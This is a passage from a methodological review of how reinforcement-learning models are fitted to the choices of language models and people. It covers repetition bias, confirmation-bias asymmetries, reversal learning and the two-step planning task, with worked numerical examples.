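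The language models' low β values in the four-machine task are also misleading. Every model had a lower β than people, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as more random exploration, but the same rule predicted the models' choices much better than people's. It gave GPT-4o-mini's choices a typical probability of 0.94, compared with 0.54 for people's, and the other models were also more predictable than people. In this rule β is the weight on learned value, so a player with a low β can still be predictable if uncertainty or repetition strongly affects its choices. The ranking also depends on which other terms the rule includes, since nine of the 11 language-model conditions had a higher β than people when Zhang and colleagues fitted β alone.

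Their parameter-recovery test accurately recovered the average parameters of 100 simulated players. But the researchers drew those players' parameters from the human estimates, which are far from the language models' strongly negative bonuses, so the test doesn't show whether the method can accurately recover bonuses that negative.

### Separating the search for evidence from its use

A task avoids some of this ambiguity if its reward depends only on the last choice. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre et al., 2026) uses four buttons that turn red or green when pressed. One button turns red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in each round, and then names the one that favours red. No rounds follow this final choice, so a weak link between the evidence and the answer can't be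 exploration.

Because the task's probabilities are known, the researchers could calculate after every round how likely each button was to be the biased one. They used these calculations to split each player's shortfall in success rate into a sampling loss, from pressing uninformative buttons, and an inference loss, from drawing the wrong conclusion. A perfect player succeeds in 67.8% of games. The 46 people who finished succeeded in about 61%, as did the best language model, GPT-5 mini.

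Eight models played at both low and high reasoning effort. The higher effort reduced inference loss by an average of 10.9 percentage points but sampling loss by only 3.0. People and high-effort models ended up with opposite weaknesses:

| Player | Sampling loss | Inference loss |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 points | 5.8 points |
| Language models with extended reasoning | 5.1 points | 2.9 points |

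The fitted equations have separate parameters for the search stage and the final choice. The sharpness of the final choice acts as an inverse temperature with a natural reference point of 1. At that value, a model with perfect memory and no bias towards particular buttons names each button as often as it is likely to be right. At higher values, it names the most likely button more consistently. Weak models had values near zero, and sharpness alone accounted for 63% of the differences in inference loss between language models. Extended reasoning usually raised sharpness, while the corresponding parameter for the search stage rose less and stayed below the optimal level.

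Guiomar and colleagues ran more checks on these parameters than most studies in this field do. They recovered the parameters from simulated data, and games simulated with the fitted parameters reproduced the players' inference losses closely (correlation of 0.95) and their sampling losses fairly well (0.75).

In the search stage, unlike in the horizon task, the best strategy is to keep pressing the available button most likely to be biased, so a bonus for lesser-known buttons would hurt. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost regardless of the evidence. With extended reasoning, the button it pressed by the end of a 15-round game had an average probability of 61% of being the biased one, compared with 80% for the button it named as biased. Too little thinking is unlikely to explain this gap, at least in the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, which at high effort wrote about 8,000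 to 12,000 tokens when sampling and 2,000 to 5,000 for the final decision.

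## Repeating a choice whatever it paid

A player who keeps choosing one machine may have learned that it pays well, or may tend to repeat choices regardless of what they pay. Psychologists call the second tendency perseveration, or repetition bias. If the fitted equations leave it out, it distorts the estimates of the other parameters. A player who repeats choices can then appear to learn little from losses, or to follow its learned values very strictly.

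### Adding repetition to the choice rule

*Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, by Michiyo Sugawara and Kentaro Katahira, adds repetition to the softmax rule. With ρ as the repetition weight, the rule is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[β(V_A − V_B) + ρ(C_A − C_B)]))

C_A and C_B are choice traces, which track how often and how recently the player chose each option. A positive ρ makes the player repeat itself, and a negative ρ makes it switch. The traces change after every choice:

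C ← C + τ(1 − C) for the chosen option

C ← C + τ(0 − C) for the other option

This is the delta rule applied to choices instead of rewards, with τ as its learning rate. If τ = 1, only the last choice counts, and ρ is a bonus for repeating it. A lower τ gives the player a longer memory of its own choices. With τ = 0.3, five choices of A in a row raise A's trace from 0 to 0.83. If the player then tries B once, A's trace drops to 0.58 and B's rises to 0.30, so the bonus is still larger for A. With τ = 1, that single choice would have shifted the whole bonus to B.

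### Position and label biases

A language model may also prefer an option because of its position in the prompt or its name, and only some designs can distinguish these preferences from repetition. If the program shuffles the order of the options on every trial, a position bias makes the language model switch between them. A label bias pushes every run towards the same letter, whereas repetition keeps each run on whichever option it happened to settle on.

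In their March 2026 study, Wang and colleagues concluded that their three models turned a slight preference for the first-listed planet, Planet X, into stubborn choices. Almost every run started with X, but runs often then stuck to Planet Y. When both planets paid equally often, only Gemini-2.5 clearly favoured X overall, by up to 11 percentage points from an even split (with a margin of 6 points). GPT-4.1 leaned 3 to 5 points towards X and DeepSeek's model about 3 points towards Y, both within the margin. Being listed first therefore doesn't explain which planet most runs settled on.

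Names that carry meaning can influence choices more than single letters do. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) assigns different names to three options with high, medium and low average rewards, in scenarios about slot machines, a farm and clothing recommendations. It concludes that expectations attached to the names bias how language models explore. In such a task, a language model might keep choosing a poor option because its name sounds promising, and a fit without a term for labels could count this as repetition.

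### How repetition passes for optimism

Consider a learner with α = 0.3, β = 5, both values at 0.5, and a bonus of 1 for repeating its last choice. If it picks A and wins, the difference in value between A and the other option contributes 0.75 and the bonus adds 1, so the total is 1.75 and the probability of choosing A again is 0.85. If it picks A and loses, the difference in value contributes −0.75, so the total is 0.25 and the probability is 0.56.

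A model with two learning rates and no bonus can fit these choices only through values. With β still at 5, an α⁺ of 0.7 matches the 0.85 after a win. No α⁻ can match the 0.56 after a loss, because a loss cannot raise A's value above B's. The closest the model can get is 0.50, when α⁻ is zero. The fit would then describe a learner that ignores losses, even though the real one learns equally from wins and losses.

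Longer sequences of outcomes start to expose the error:

| Outcomes of A so far | Equal rates of 0.3, repetition bonus of 1 | No bonus, α⁺ = 0.7, α⁻ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| win | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| loss | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| two wins | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| win, then loss | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| loss, then win | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| two losses | 0.43 | 0.50 |

To match the 0.68 after a win and a loss, α⁻ would have to be about 0.23, which would make the prediction after a single loss worse. A fit to a whole run must balance these errors, but the false asymmetry remains. Sugawara and Katahira simulated 100 learners with equal rates of 0.5 and a ρ of 1.5, and the two-rate model estimated a higher learning rate for wins than for losses. Adding a repetition term to the fitted model removed this bias.

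Fitting a model with one learning rate and a repetition term to simulated learners that had unequal rates and no tendency to repeat produced the opposite error, a false finding of repetition. Only a hybrid model, with both unequal rates and a choice trace, gave roughly the right answer in each case.

A player's choices can be predictable from earlier choices even when the player has no habit of repeating them. In *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, Xie (2026) simulated players on a four-machine task with drifting payouts. In one condition, the players followed learned values and had no tendency to repeat choices. Xie trained a Llama model to predict their choices, and with the rewards in its input, it assigned the actual choice a typical probability of 0.68. A version trained without the rewards assigned 0.62, compared with 0.25 for guessing. Players who have found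 a good machine keep choosing it, so their past choices reveal much of what they have learned.

### What repetition would predict for Claude

The models that Schubert and colleagues fitted to Claude v1.3's choices had no repetition term. A tendency to repeat choices could by itself produce the asymmetry they found for the machine Claude chose. It could also explain why the asymmetry reversed for the other machine and was absent when someone else made the choice.

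The worked example covers the machine Claude chose. With full feedback, a repetition bonus makes it look as if every outcome that favours the chosen machine counts for more, including losses on the other machine. Sugawara and Katahira also simulated this case. Their learners had the same learning rate for all four kinds of outcome, but fitting a model without a repetition term produced an apparent confirmation bias.

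A player that repeats only its own choices should show equal learning rates for another player's wins and losses, because those results create no repetition for the fit to account for. A language model that tended to name the machine listed most recently in the prompt would also copy the other player's machine, after wins and losses alike, and the fit would show a false asymmetry there too. The equal rates, for which the evidence was weak, therefore count against this kind of copying but not against a habit of repeating one's own choices.

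### The dispute over human data

In 2018, Katahira used simulations to raise this problem for human studies. Sugawara and Katahira then tested it on 143 people in an online experiment. With partial feedback, fitting the usual two-rate model gave a higher learning rate for wins than for losses. Adding a bonus for repeating the last choice reduced the difference, and adding a decaying trace of past choices removed it. With full feedback, the decaying trace also removed the confirmation bias.

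They also reanalysed the data from *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, which had 20 participants per condition. That study had favoured its two-rate model over a repetition model, but the repetition term covered only the last choice. With a decaying trace of past choices instead, the bias disappeared under partial feedback and shrank under full feedback. A hybrid model doesn't explain away every asymmetry, however. In an older dataset of 16 people who learned more from losses than from wins, the asymmetry remained and the repetition weight was close to zero.

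Palminteri replied in *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2023), which reanalysed nine experiments with 363 people and 126,192 trials. Including a decaying trace significantly reduced the estimated confirmation bias, but the bias remained significant across the experiments together and in most of them separately.

Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2025), in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, found that even the hybrid model can yield a learning asymmetry that isn't there. They fitted a model with equal learning rates and a choice trace to ten experiments, simulated 1,001 datasets per participant from the fitted values, and then fitted the hybrid model to the simulated data. These fits showed a false confirmation bias in nearly every experiment. Part of the cause was a prior that pulled the repetition weight towards zero, so that some of the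 repetition was attributed to the learning rates instead. Removing the priors helped, but in a simulated full-feedback task the false bias stayed significant until a dataset had about 7,000 trials, whereas human experiments usually have a few hundred. With the priors, the two explanations could be clearly distinguished only at around 100,000 trials.

To correct for this, they simulate how large an asymmetry equal-rate learners would appear to have, then test whether the participants' asymmetry is larger. Five of the ten experiments showed a real confirmation bias when they measured it as the difference between the two rates, and four did when they divided that difference by the sum of the rates. Both groups from Lefebvre and colleagues' study, which supplied Claude's first task, showed the bias on the plain difference, as did the full-feedback experiment behind Claude's second task. The average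 over all ten experiments was also significant, so the human data now support both tendencies. Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2025), in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, go on to compare how useful the two tendencies are to the person who has them.

These results mean that adding a repetition term is not enough when fitting a language model's short runs separately. In Schubert and colleagues' first task, each run has 96 choices, and their method uses priors.

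### A task in which the better planet changes

Repetition should be easiest to see when the best choice changes. In the reversal-learning study whose inverse temperatures appeared above, published by Wang and colleagues in April 2026, GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 chose between planets E and V for 250 trials. The task moved between three states. In the first, choosing E won 80% of the time and choosing V won 20%. The second swapped these probabilities, and in the third both choices won half the time.

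The state changed once at least seven of the last ten choices had gone to a target planet, or after 16 trials at the latest. The target was the better planet if there was one. In the even state, it was the planet that had been worse before. In the fixed order, the states cycled through E better, even, and V better. In the random order, each of the other two states was equally likely to come next. The prompt included a warning that the better planet might change several times and a list of the model's own choices and their outcomes.

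Wang and colleagues also reversed the order of the planets and tried other letters, and the learning curves were similar. They chose E and V as the pair least sensitive to order. Position and labels are therefore unlikely to have driven the average results, though either could still have affected individual runs.

All three models stayed with a planet after more than 93% of wins. They switched after losses much less often than people did. The perseveration column counts how many trials in a row a player kept choosing the previously better planet after a change. The human figures come from an earlier study.

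| Player | Order of states | Switched after a loss | Perseveration, in trials | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | fixed | 4% | 19.6 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | random | 4% | 27.4 | 118 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | fixed | 24% | 7.2 | 126 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | random | 21% | 10.1 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | fixed | 24% | 7.3 | 120 |
| GPT-5.2 | random | 21% | 10.9 | 131 |
| People | | 50% | 2.9 | 137 |

The two win probabilities add up to 1 in every state, so choosing at random would win 125 times on average. DeepSeek-V3.2 won only 84 times in the fixed order. A player that never switched would win roughly 100 to 115 times, so repetition alone can't explain the result. The model must also have switched at bad moments. It probably tended to leave the old planet after about 20 trials, when that planet was no longer the worse one.

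Wang and colleagues conclude that unpredictable changes made the models more persistent while reducing the reward they missed. Their measures could produce much of this pattern without any change in behaviour. No state lasts longer than 16 trials, yet DeepSeek's average perseveration is 20 to 27 trials, so the count must continue into later states, where the old planet may be a good choice again. In the random order, the task can also go from a state that favours E to the even state and then back to favouring E. Under the transition rule, a quarter of the states with a better planet favour the same planet as the last state that had one. Staying with that planet is then correct, but it counts as perseveration.

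The same quarter lowers the measured number of missed coins. In the fixed order, Gemini-3-Flash missed an expected 403 coins after each change and GPT-5.2 missed 459. If the models missed no coins after a quarter of the changes and as many as before after the rest, these figures would fall to about 303 and 344. The measured figures in the random order were 317 and 369. The small drop in switching after losses is better evidence that these two models became more persistent, because that measure compares only neighbouring trials within one state.

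### When a loss on one planet counts for the other

Wang and colleagues fitted two reinforcement-learning models. The simpler one has separate learning rates for wins and losses and updates only the chosen planet's value. The extended one also updates the other planet's value as if that planet had produced the opposite outcome, and scales this update by a parameter κ between 0 and 1. With wins recorded as +1, losses as −1 and both values starting at 0, a win raises the chosen planet's value to α⁺ and lowers the other's to −κα⁺, leaving a gap of α⁺(1 + κ).

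The extended model changes the explanation of the models' rigidity:

| Player | Order | α⁺ and α⁻, simpler model | β, simpler model | α⁺ and α⁻, extended model | β, extended model | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | fixed | 0.42, 0.03 | 3.3 | 0.47, 0.02 | 2.5 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | random | 0.14, 0.03 | 7.5 | 0.52, 0.02 | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | fixed | 0.25, 0.26 | 7.4 | 0.37, 0.14 | 4.7 | 0.85 |
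| Gemini-3-Flash | random | 0.25, 0.26 | 8.5 | 0.38, 0.15 | 5.6 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.2 | fixed | 0.20, 0.12 | 5.9 | 0.26, 0.08 | 3.3 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.2 | random | 0.18, 0.11 | 7.0 | 0.26, 0.09 | 3.8 | 0.82 |
| People | | 0.94, 0.76 | 1.3 | 0.98, 0.50 | 1.3 | 0.40 |

In the simpler model, Gemini-3-Flash appears to learn equally fast from wins and losses, and to be rigid because it follows its values very strictly. In the extended model, it learns more than twice as fast from wins as from losses. DeepSeek-V3.2 also appears to become much more deterministic in the random order under the simpler model, but in the extended model its β is the same in both orders. Only DeepSeek's very low learning rate for losses appears in every fit.

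Wang and colleagues compare the extra update to a confirmation bias, because each win lowers the alternative's value. In this task, though, the update is mostly justified. Outside the even state, one planet usually wins and the other usually loses, so a loss on E is evidence for V. The update also helps the player switch planets, since each loss raises the alternative's value. A high κ could therefore mean that a model had picked up the structure of the task, which the prompt hinted at.

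### What a repetition term would settle

Neither fit includes a repetition term, so persistence has to show up as a low α⁻, a high β or a high κ. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an apparently deterministic policy may reflect "unmodelled action repetition biases that are not value-based". Slow switching after a reversal doesn't distinguish unequal learning rates from repetition, because Vidal-Perez and colleagues showed in simulations that both produce it.

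A fit with two learning rates, the extra update and a decaying choice trace could distinguish between the explanations for DeepSeek-V3.2. If its α⁻ rose towards its α⁺ and the repetition weight was large, the model would have been learning from losses while a habit of repeating choices kept it from switching. If α⁻ stayed near 0.03 and the repetition weight was near zero, the evidence would favour weak learning from losses.

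Long losing streaks should be the most informative part of the data. With an α⁻ of 0.03, the first loss closes 3% of the gap between a planet's value and −1, and ten losses close 26%, so the probability of staying would fall slowly over the streak. With an α⁻ of 0.3, those figures are 30% and 97%. A player with this higher learning rate and a strong habit would become less likely to stay over the first few losses, then level off at a probability that depends on the habit. Researchers could plot the probability of staying against the number of consecutive losses from the existing choices before fitting any model.

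Language-model studies also have larger samples. Each model made 50,000 choices in each order, far more than the roughly 7,000 that were enough to distinguish the two explanations in simulations of human learners. This comparison holds only if all 200 runs share the same parameters. Because the language models' parameters differ so much from people's, researchers would still need to simulate learners with parameters like the models' to find out how many choices they need.

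Vidal-Perez and colleagues also propose a task that distinguishes between the explanations without fitting a model. It has four machines, two with an average payout of 2 and two with an average of 1. Within each pair, one machine's payouts vary twice as much as the other's. During learning, each higher-paying machine appears with a lower-paying one, and the player sees both payouts. The player then chooses between machines with the same average, without feedback.

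Confirmation bias makes the player overweight high payouts from the good machines it usually chooses and low payouts from the poor ones it usually rejects, so the player should prefer the more variable of the two good machines and the less variable of the two poor ones. Repetition shouldn't create a preference within either pair, because the player has chosen both machines about equally often. Relative value encoding shouldn't either, because each good machine pays more than its partner in about 81% of rounds.

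### Language-model studies that measured repetition

Zhang and colleagues included a repetition term in their comparison of people and language models. People tended to repeat their last choice, whereas the language models showed no consistent pattern, which is evidence against the idea that all language models tend to repeat their choices. But the term covers only the last choice, which was not enough to remove the false asymmetry in people. The underlying learning rule also treats good and bad surprises alike, so a language model that learned more from good ones could appear to repeat choices regardless of reward.

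The repetition weights are also hard to compare between players, because the choice rule multiplies each weight by β, which differs between players. In the two-machine games, people had a β of 0.44, so a weight of 10 points would add 4.4 to their log-odds of repeating a choice. GPT-4o-mini had a β of 0.21 when answering directly, so the same weight would add 2.1.

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) measures persistence with a goal rather than with a single option. Players choose to fill a net with crabs, octopuses or fish, and can switch animals partway through. Each language model played 40 times. Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro had persistence bias parameters similar to people's, while those of other models ranged from one extreme to the other. Despite this similarity, Qwen3 32B completed fewer goals than people, possibly because it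 was worse at picking the best alternative after giving up a goal.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) tested the effect of repetition directly by taking a list of past choices in a ten-option bandit task, repeating its last entry up to 100 times, and recording what the language model chose next. The experimenters counted choosing the repeated option as frequency bias only if another option in the list was better. A small model with 2 billion parameters often showed this bias, and training it further on rewards from its own choices reduced the bias but did not remove it. Because the experimenters inserted the repetitions, the model's own preferences could not have caused them. In ordinary runs those preferences might cause the repetitions, and fitting a reinforcement-learning model can never fully rule that out.

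## Telling planning from habit with the two-step task

In a bandit task, a choice leads straight to its payout, so the player has nothing to plan. To find out whether a player plans, psychologists use tasks in which the first choice only affects where the player ends up next. Model-free learning repeats whatever first action ended in reward, and psychologists associate it with habit. Model-based learning uses knowledge of which action leads to which state, and of where the rewards currently are, to work out the best first action. The "model" in both names is the player's knowledge of the task, not a language model or the equations that researchers fit.

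### Common and rare transitions

The standard test is the two-step task. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, gave it to 17 people for 201 trials each. On each trial, the player first chooses between two options, A and B. Option A leads to state a 70% of the time (its common transition) and to state b 30% of the time (its rare transition). For B, the percentages are reversed. In either state, the player chooses between two more options, and the chosen option pays money or nothing. The four chances of a payment drift slowly and independently between 25% and 75%, so the player has to keep learning, but the transition probabilities never change.

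Daw and colleagues labelled the options with Tibetan characters that meant nothing in the task. They told participants that each first-stage option mostly led to one of the two states, but not which one, so participants had to learn this from experience.

Suppose a player picks A, lands in state b through a rare transition, and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to pick A again because A led to a win, while a model-based learner becomes more likely to pick B because B usually leads to state b.

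### The four stay probabilities

To keep the example simple, suppose each second-stage state has only one option. Let all values start at 0.5, with a learning rate α of 0.3 and an inverse temperature β of 5. The model-free learner applies the delta rule directly to its first-stage choice. After choosing A, it therefore chooses A again with probability 0.68 after a win and 0.32 after a loss, as in the earlier bandit example, regardless of which transition occurred.

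The model-based learner updates the value of the state it visited, then calculates the value of each first option from the two state values:

Q(A) = 0.7 V_a + 0.3 V_b

Q(B) = 0.3 V_a + 0.7 V_b

The difference between the options is 0.4(V_a − V_b). After a win in state a, V_a is 0.65 and the difference is 0.06, so the probability of choosing A is 0.57. After a win in state b, the difference is −0.06 and the probability is 0.43.

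| Last trial, after choosing A | Model-free: probability of choosing A again | Model-based: probability of choosing A again |
|---|---|---|
| common transition, win | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| rare transition, win | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| common transition, loss | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| rare transition, loss | 0.32 | 0.57 |

In the real task, each state has two options, and a planner values the state by the better one. If both options start at 0.5, a loss on one leaves the other at 0.5, so the state's value doesn't change. Losses therefore affect a planner's next first-stage choice less than wins do.

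Researchers summarise the four probabilities with a logistic regression:

log-odds of staying = b₀ + b₁ · reward + b₂ · transition + b₃ · interaction

The reward term is 0.5 after a win and −0.5 after a loss, and the transition term is 0.5 after a common transition and −0.5 after a rare one. The interaction term is 0.5 after a win with a common transition or a loss with a rare one, and −0.5 otherwise. In the example, the model-free learner has a reward coefficient (b₁) of 1.5 and an interaction coefficient (b₃) of zero, while the model-based learner has a b₁ of zero and a b₃ of 0.6. A positive b₃ is the usual evidence for planning.

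People showed both effects in Daw and colleagues' data. The reward effect was reliably positive in 14 of the 17 participants, the interaction in 10, and both in seven. The constant b₀ was also positive, so people tended to repeat their first choice whatever had happened.

### The mixing weight

To measure how much a player plans, Daw and colleagues fitted a hybrid model that calculates both kinds of value and mixes them:

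Q(A) = w · Q_MB(A) + (1 − w) · Q_MF(A)

Q_MB and Q_MF are the model-based and model-free values. The mixing weight w is 0 for a purely model-free learner and 1 for a pure planner. The median w across participants was 0.39, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 0.29 and 0.59. With w at 0.39, the probability of staying in the example becomes 0.64 after a common win, 0.58 after a rare win, 0.36 after a common loss and 0.42 after a rare loss.

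The regression coefficients are a poor substitute for w, because a researcher who compares them directly will underestimate planning. In the example, b₁ equals 1.5(1 − w) and b₃ equals 0.6w, so a learner that gives both kinds of value equal weight has a reward effect 2.5 times as large as its interaction effect. The two coefficients are equal only when w is about 0.71.

The hybrid model has seven parameters: w, a learning rate and an inverse temperature for each stage, a bonus for repeating the previous first-stage choice, and λ, which controls how the model-free part assigns credit. With λ at 1, as in the example, only the final payment updates the value of the first choice. With λ at 0, that value moves towards the learned value of the option the player picked in the second stage. The median λ was 0.57.

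Brain scans gave some independent support for w in people. In participants with a higher w, activity in the ventral striatum, a region associated with prediction errors, depended more on planned values. The correlation was moderate (r² = 0.28) and came from only 17 people.

### GPT-3 on planets X and Y

In 2022, Binz and Schulz tested the largest of the four GPT-3 models then available on a space-travel version of the task. The player takes a spaceship to planet X or planet Y and arrives at the chosen planet with a probability of 0.7, and otherwise at the other one. Two aliens live on each planet, and trading with one of them yields either treasures or junk. As in Daw and colleagues' task, each alien's chance of giving treasures starts between 25% and 75% and drifts slowly. Binz and Schulz collected 200 runs of 20 rounds each.

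GPT-3 was less likely to repeat its choice of spaceship after a rare transition led to treasure (t = −6.16), and more likely to repeat it after a rare transition led to junk (t = 2.33). Binz and Schulz concluded that GPT-3 "relies on a deliberate model-based approach". They noted that this conflicted with their finding that GPT-3 gave the intuitive but wrong answer to all three puzzles of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short test of whether people stop to think.

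The two tests have 1,982 and 1,814 degrees of freedom, and 200 runs of 20 rounds contain 3,800 pairs of successive rounds. These numbers suggest that one test compared common with rare transitions over 1,984 rounds that ended in treasures, and the other did the same over 1,816 rounds that ended in junk. If so, the tests do measure the interaction, although they treat all rounds as independent when rounds from the same run share a history. Binz and Schulz analysed only the probabilities of staying, so the experiment gives no estimate of w. A single run has only 40 choices, too few to fit the hybrid model's seven parameters reliably, but pooling all the runs would provide 8,000.

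Going by the same numbers, GPT-3 found treasures in about 52% of rounds, compared with an average of 50% for random choices. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) simulated model-free and model-based learners on Daw and colleagues' task, using the parameters that earned the most. Both won on about 56% of trials. The simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) likewise showed no gain in accuracy from planning. A high score in this task is therefore not evidence of planning, and the case that GPT-3 planned depends entirely on the interaction.

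### Getting the interaction without planning

A model-free learner can show the interaction because of how the analysis sorts trials. Akam and colleagues demonstrated this in a simplified task that rewards planning more. Common transitions happened 80% of the time, and each second-stage state had one option. One state gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swapped every 50 trials. A learner that strongly prefers one option is usually choosing correctly. In this task, a correct first choice leads to a common win or a rare loss 80% of the time, but an incorrect one does so only 20% of the time. Trials with those outcomes are therefore mostly ones on which the learner already strongly preferred its choice, and it repeats that choice afterwards, so the regression finds an interaction even though the learner ignores transitions.

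The effect was very small in the original task, where outcomes are less predictable. If the two states give rewards 62.5% and 37.5% of the time, common wins and rare losses together make up 62.5% of trials after correct choices and 37.5% after incorrect ones. GPT-3's result is therefore mostly safe from this problem. But researchers who make the task more rewarding, so that planning is worthwhile for a language model, could easily bring the problem back. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare's *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (2018) gives further examples of small design changes that alter the regression's results. Akam and colleagues confirmed that adding a term for whether the last choice was correct removes the false interaction in their simplified task.

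A different problem comes from strategies that produce the interaction through a fixed habit. One of Akam and colleagues' simulated learners used the last outcome as a cue:

| Last outcome | Next first choice |
|---|---|
| win in state a | A |
| loss in state a | B |
| win in state b | B |
| loss in state b | A |

Under this rule, the learner repeats A after a common win or a rare loss and switches to B after a rare win or a common loss. The learner shows the strongest possible interaction without calculating where A leads. Analyzing earlier trials distinguishes this rule from planning, because the rule uses only the last trial, whereas earlier trials also influence a planner with a moderate learning rate.

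A more sophisticated learner uses many past outcomes to estimate which state currently gives more reward, and habitually makes a fixed choice for each possible estimate. This learner's choices look like a planner's even when the regression includes earlier trials. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart by comparing how well each model fitted, but they used ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials, and the differences in fit were small on the original task.

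They doubt that these habits explain most human results. Learning them takes long experience, but participants usually complete only about 200 trials, after researchers have explained the task's structure.

### A network trained by a model-free method

An artificial network can get that long experience during training. In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a small recurrent network, which carries information forward from one step to the next, on a two-step task. They used a model-free algorithm over many episodes of ten trials each. The weights stayed fixed during testing, as they did in Schubert and colleagues' small transformers.

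In this version, common transitions happened 75% of the time, and one state gave a reward 90% of the time while the other did so 10% of the time. The more rewarding state changed at random between episodes. The trained network's probabilities of repeating its first-stage choice showed the full model-based pattern. When the researchers withheld the rewards from its input, its performance fell to chance.

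The result shows that model-free training can produce behaviour that the standard analysis classifies as planning. Knowing how a system was trained therefore isn't enough to tell how it makes choices afterwards, and this is equally true of a language model trained to predict text.

It is unclear whether the network planned. With these payouts, a correct choice leads to a common win or a rare loss 90% of the time, compared with 10% for an incorrect one, so trial sorting must have enlarged the interaction. Sorting alone would still leave a clear effect of reward, which the network did not show. A fixed habit is the more serious alternative. Each option's usual destination never changed between episodes, so the network could have learned which first choice goes with a win in which state. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues acknowledge this problem, citing Akam and colleagues.

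The same paper fitted delta-rule models to the network's choices in a bandit task whose payout probabilities changed slowly in some episodes and quickly in others. The fitted learning rate was higher in the fast-changing episodes, although the network's weights were fixed. Adding a parameter for random lapses also improved the fit, which the researchers took as a sign that the network's algorithm was "not exactly Rescorla-Wagner". The delta-rule equations approximated a more flexible way of learning, which the network had acquired by training only for reward.

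### Planners who look habitual

Errors also occur in the opposite direction. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, simulated pure planners with mistaken beliefs about the task. One type had a learning rate of 0.8 after common transitions and 0.2 after rare ones, as if rare arrivals were accidents that taught little. With one option per state, values starting at 0.5 and β at 5, such a planner repeats its first choice with these probabilities:

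| | Win | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| common transition | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| rare transition | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Averaged over the two transitions, the planner stays 57% of the time after a win and 43% after a loss. The regression would therefore show a reward effect that would be mistaken for model-free learning, though this planner has none. Fitting the hybrid model in the simulations led to the same error, giving a mixture of planning and habit.

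To test whether such misunderstandings affect people, Feher da Silva and Hare gave participants a story that explained why rare transitions happen. One version involved magic carpets and another spaceships. The transition and reward probabilities were the same as in Daw and colleagues' task.

| Version | Participants | Median w | Middle half of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daw and colleagues | 17 | 0.39 | 0.29 to 0.59 |
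| larger replication by Kool and colleagues | 206 | 0.27 | 0.00 to 0.66 |
| magic carpets | 21 | 0.76 | 0.56 to 0.84 |
| spaceships | 24 | 0.79 | 0.51 to 0.85 |

The pair had set out to study how the way stimuli are presented affects habits. In a short article that reuses the title, *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, they recall that they found negative effects of reward that neither kind of learning could explain, and concluded that participants had misunderstood the task. Their full paper, *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020), argues that people given detailed instructions show little, if any, simple model-free influence.

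The comparison is between separate studies and the story groups were small, but the difference in w is large. A reward effect remained in the spaceship version, and it also looked more like a misunderstanding than a habit. It was about equally strong when the next trial showed different first-stage stimuli with the same meaning, whereas a habit attached to particular stimuli should have weakened. The best-fitting hybrid model also failed to reproduce how people's choices depended on the previous four trials. So in people, a low w can mean that the participant misunderstood the task.

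A difference in cover story complicates the comparison between GPT-3 and people. Binz and Schulz took their human data from Daw and colleagues, whose participants saw Tibetan characters, while GPT-3 read about spaceships. The participants seemed to mix planning and habit, while GPT-3 looked like a planner, but people also look much more like planners when the task is about spaceships.

### Spaceships named after their destinations

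GPT-3 had a further advantage over Daw and colleagues' participants. In Binz and Schulz's prompt, the first choice is between "a spaceship to planet X" and "a spaceship to planet Y", so GPT-3 didn't have to learn where each option usually led. It could produce the interaction by naming the planet where it had just found treasures and switching to the other planet after junk. This is the rule in Akam and colleagues' table of cues, and an animal would need long training to learn what the prompt's wording provides.

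An even simpler process is copying the last planet mentioned. Each ship is named after the planet it usually reaches, so copying means staying with the same ship after a common transition and switching after a rare one. Binz and Schulz suggest something similar for another task. They partly attribute GPT-3's preference for options it had seen more often to its training, since a phrase that appeared recently is likely to appear again.

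Copying alone can't explain GPT-3's choices, because it would make staying less likely after rare transitions whether they led to treasures or junk. But copying combined with a tendency to return to planets that gave treasures would strengthen the effect of rare transitions after treasures and weaken it after junk. GPT-3's results show this pattern, with a much larger t-statistic after treasures. A true planner would show it too, because junk from one alien leaves the other alien's value unchanged. The reported tests don't distinguish between these explanations.

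As long as the transitions are fixed and symmetrical, no number of first choices can show whether GPT-3 had learned that ships reach their usual planet 70% of the time. A planner's preference for A depends on β × 0.4(V_a − V_b). If a player knows nothing about transition probabilities and heads for the planet it values more, its preference depends on β(V_a − V_b). With a β of 2, this player makes the same first choices as a planner with a β of 5.

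Even if GPT-3 read the destination from a name, it arguably still knew which action led to which state, which would make it model-based by definition. In that sense the conclusion is correct but modest, because the prompt provided the knowledge and using it took a single step. Binz and Schulz make the stronger claim that GPT-3 "can learn a model of the environment".

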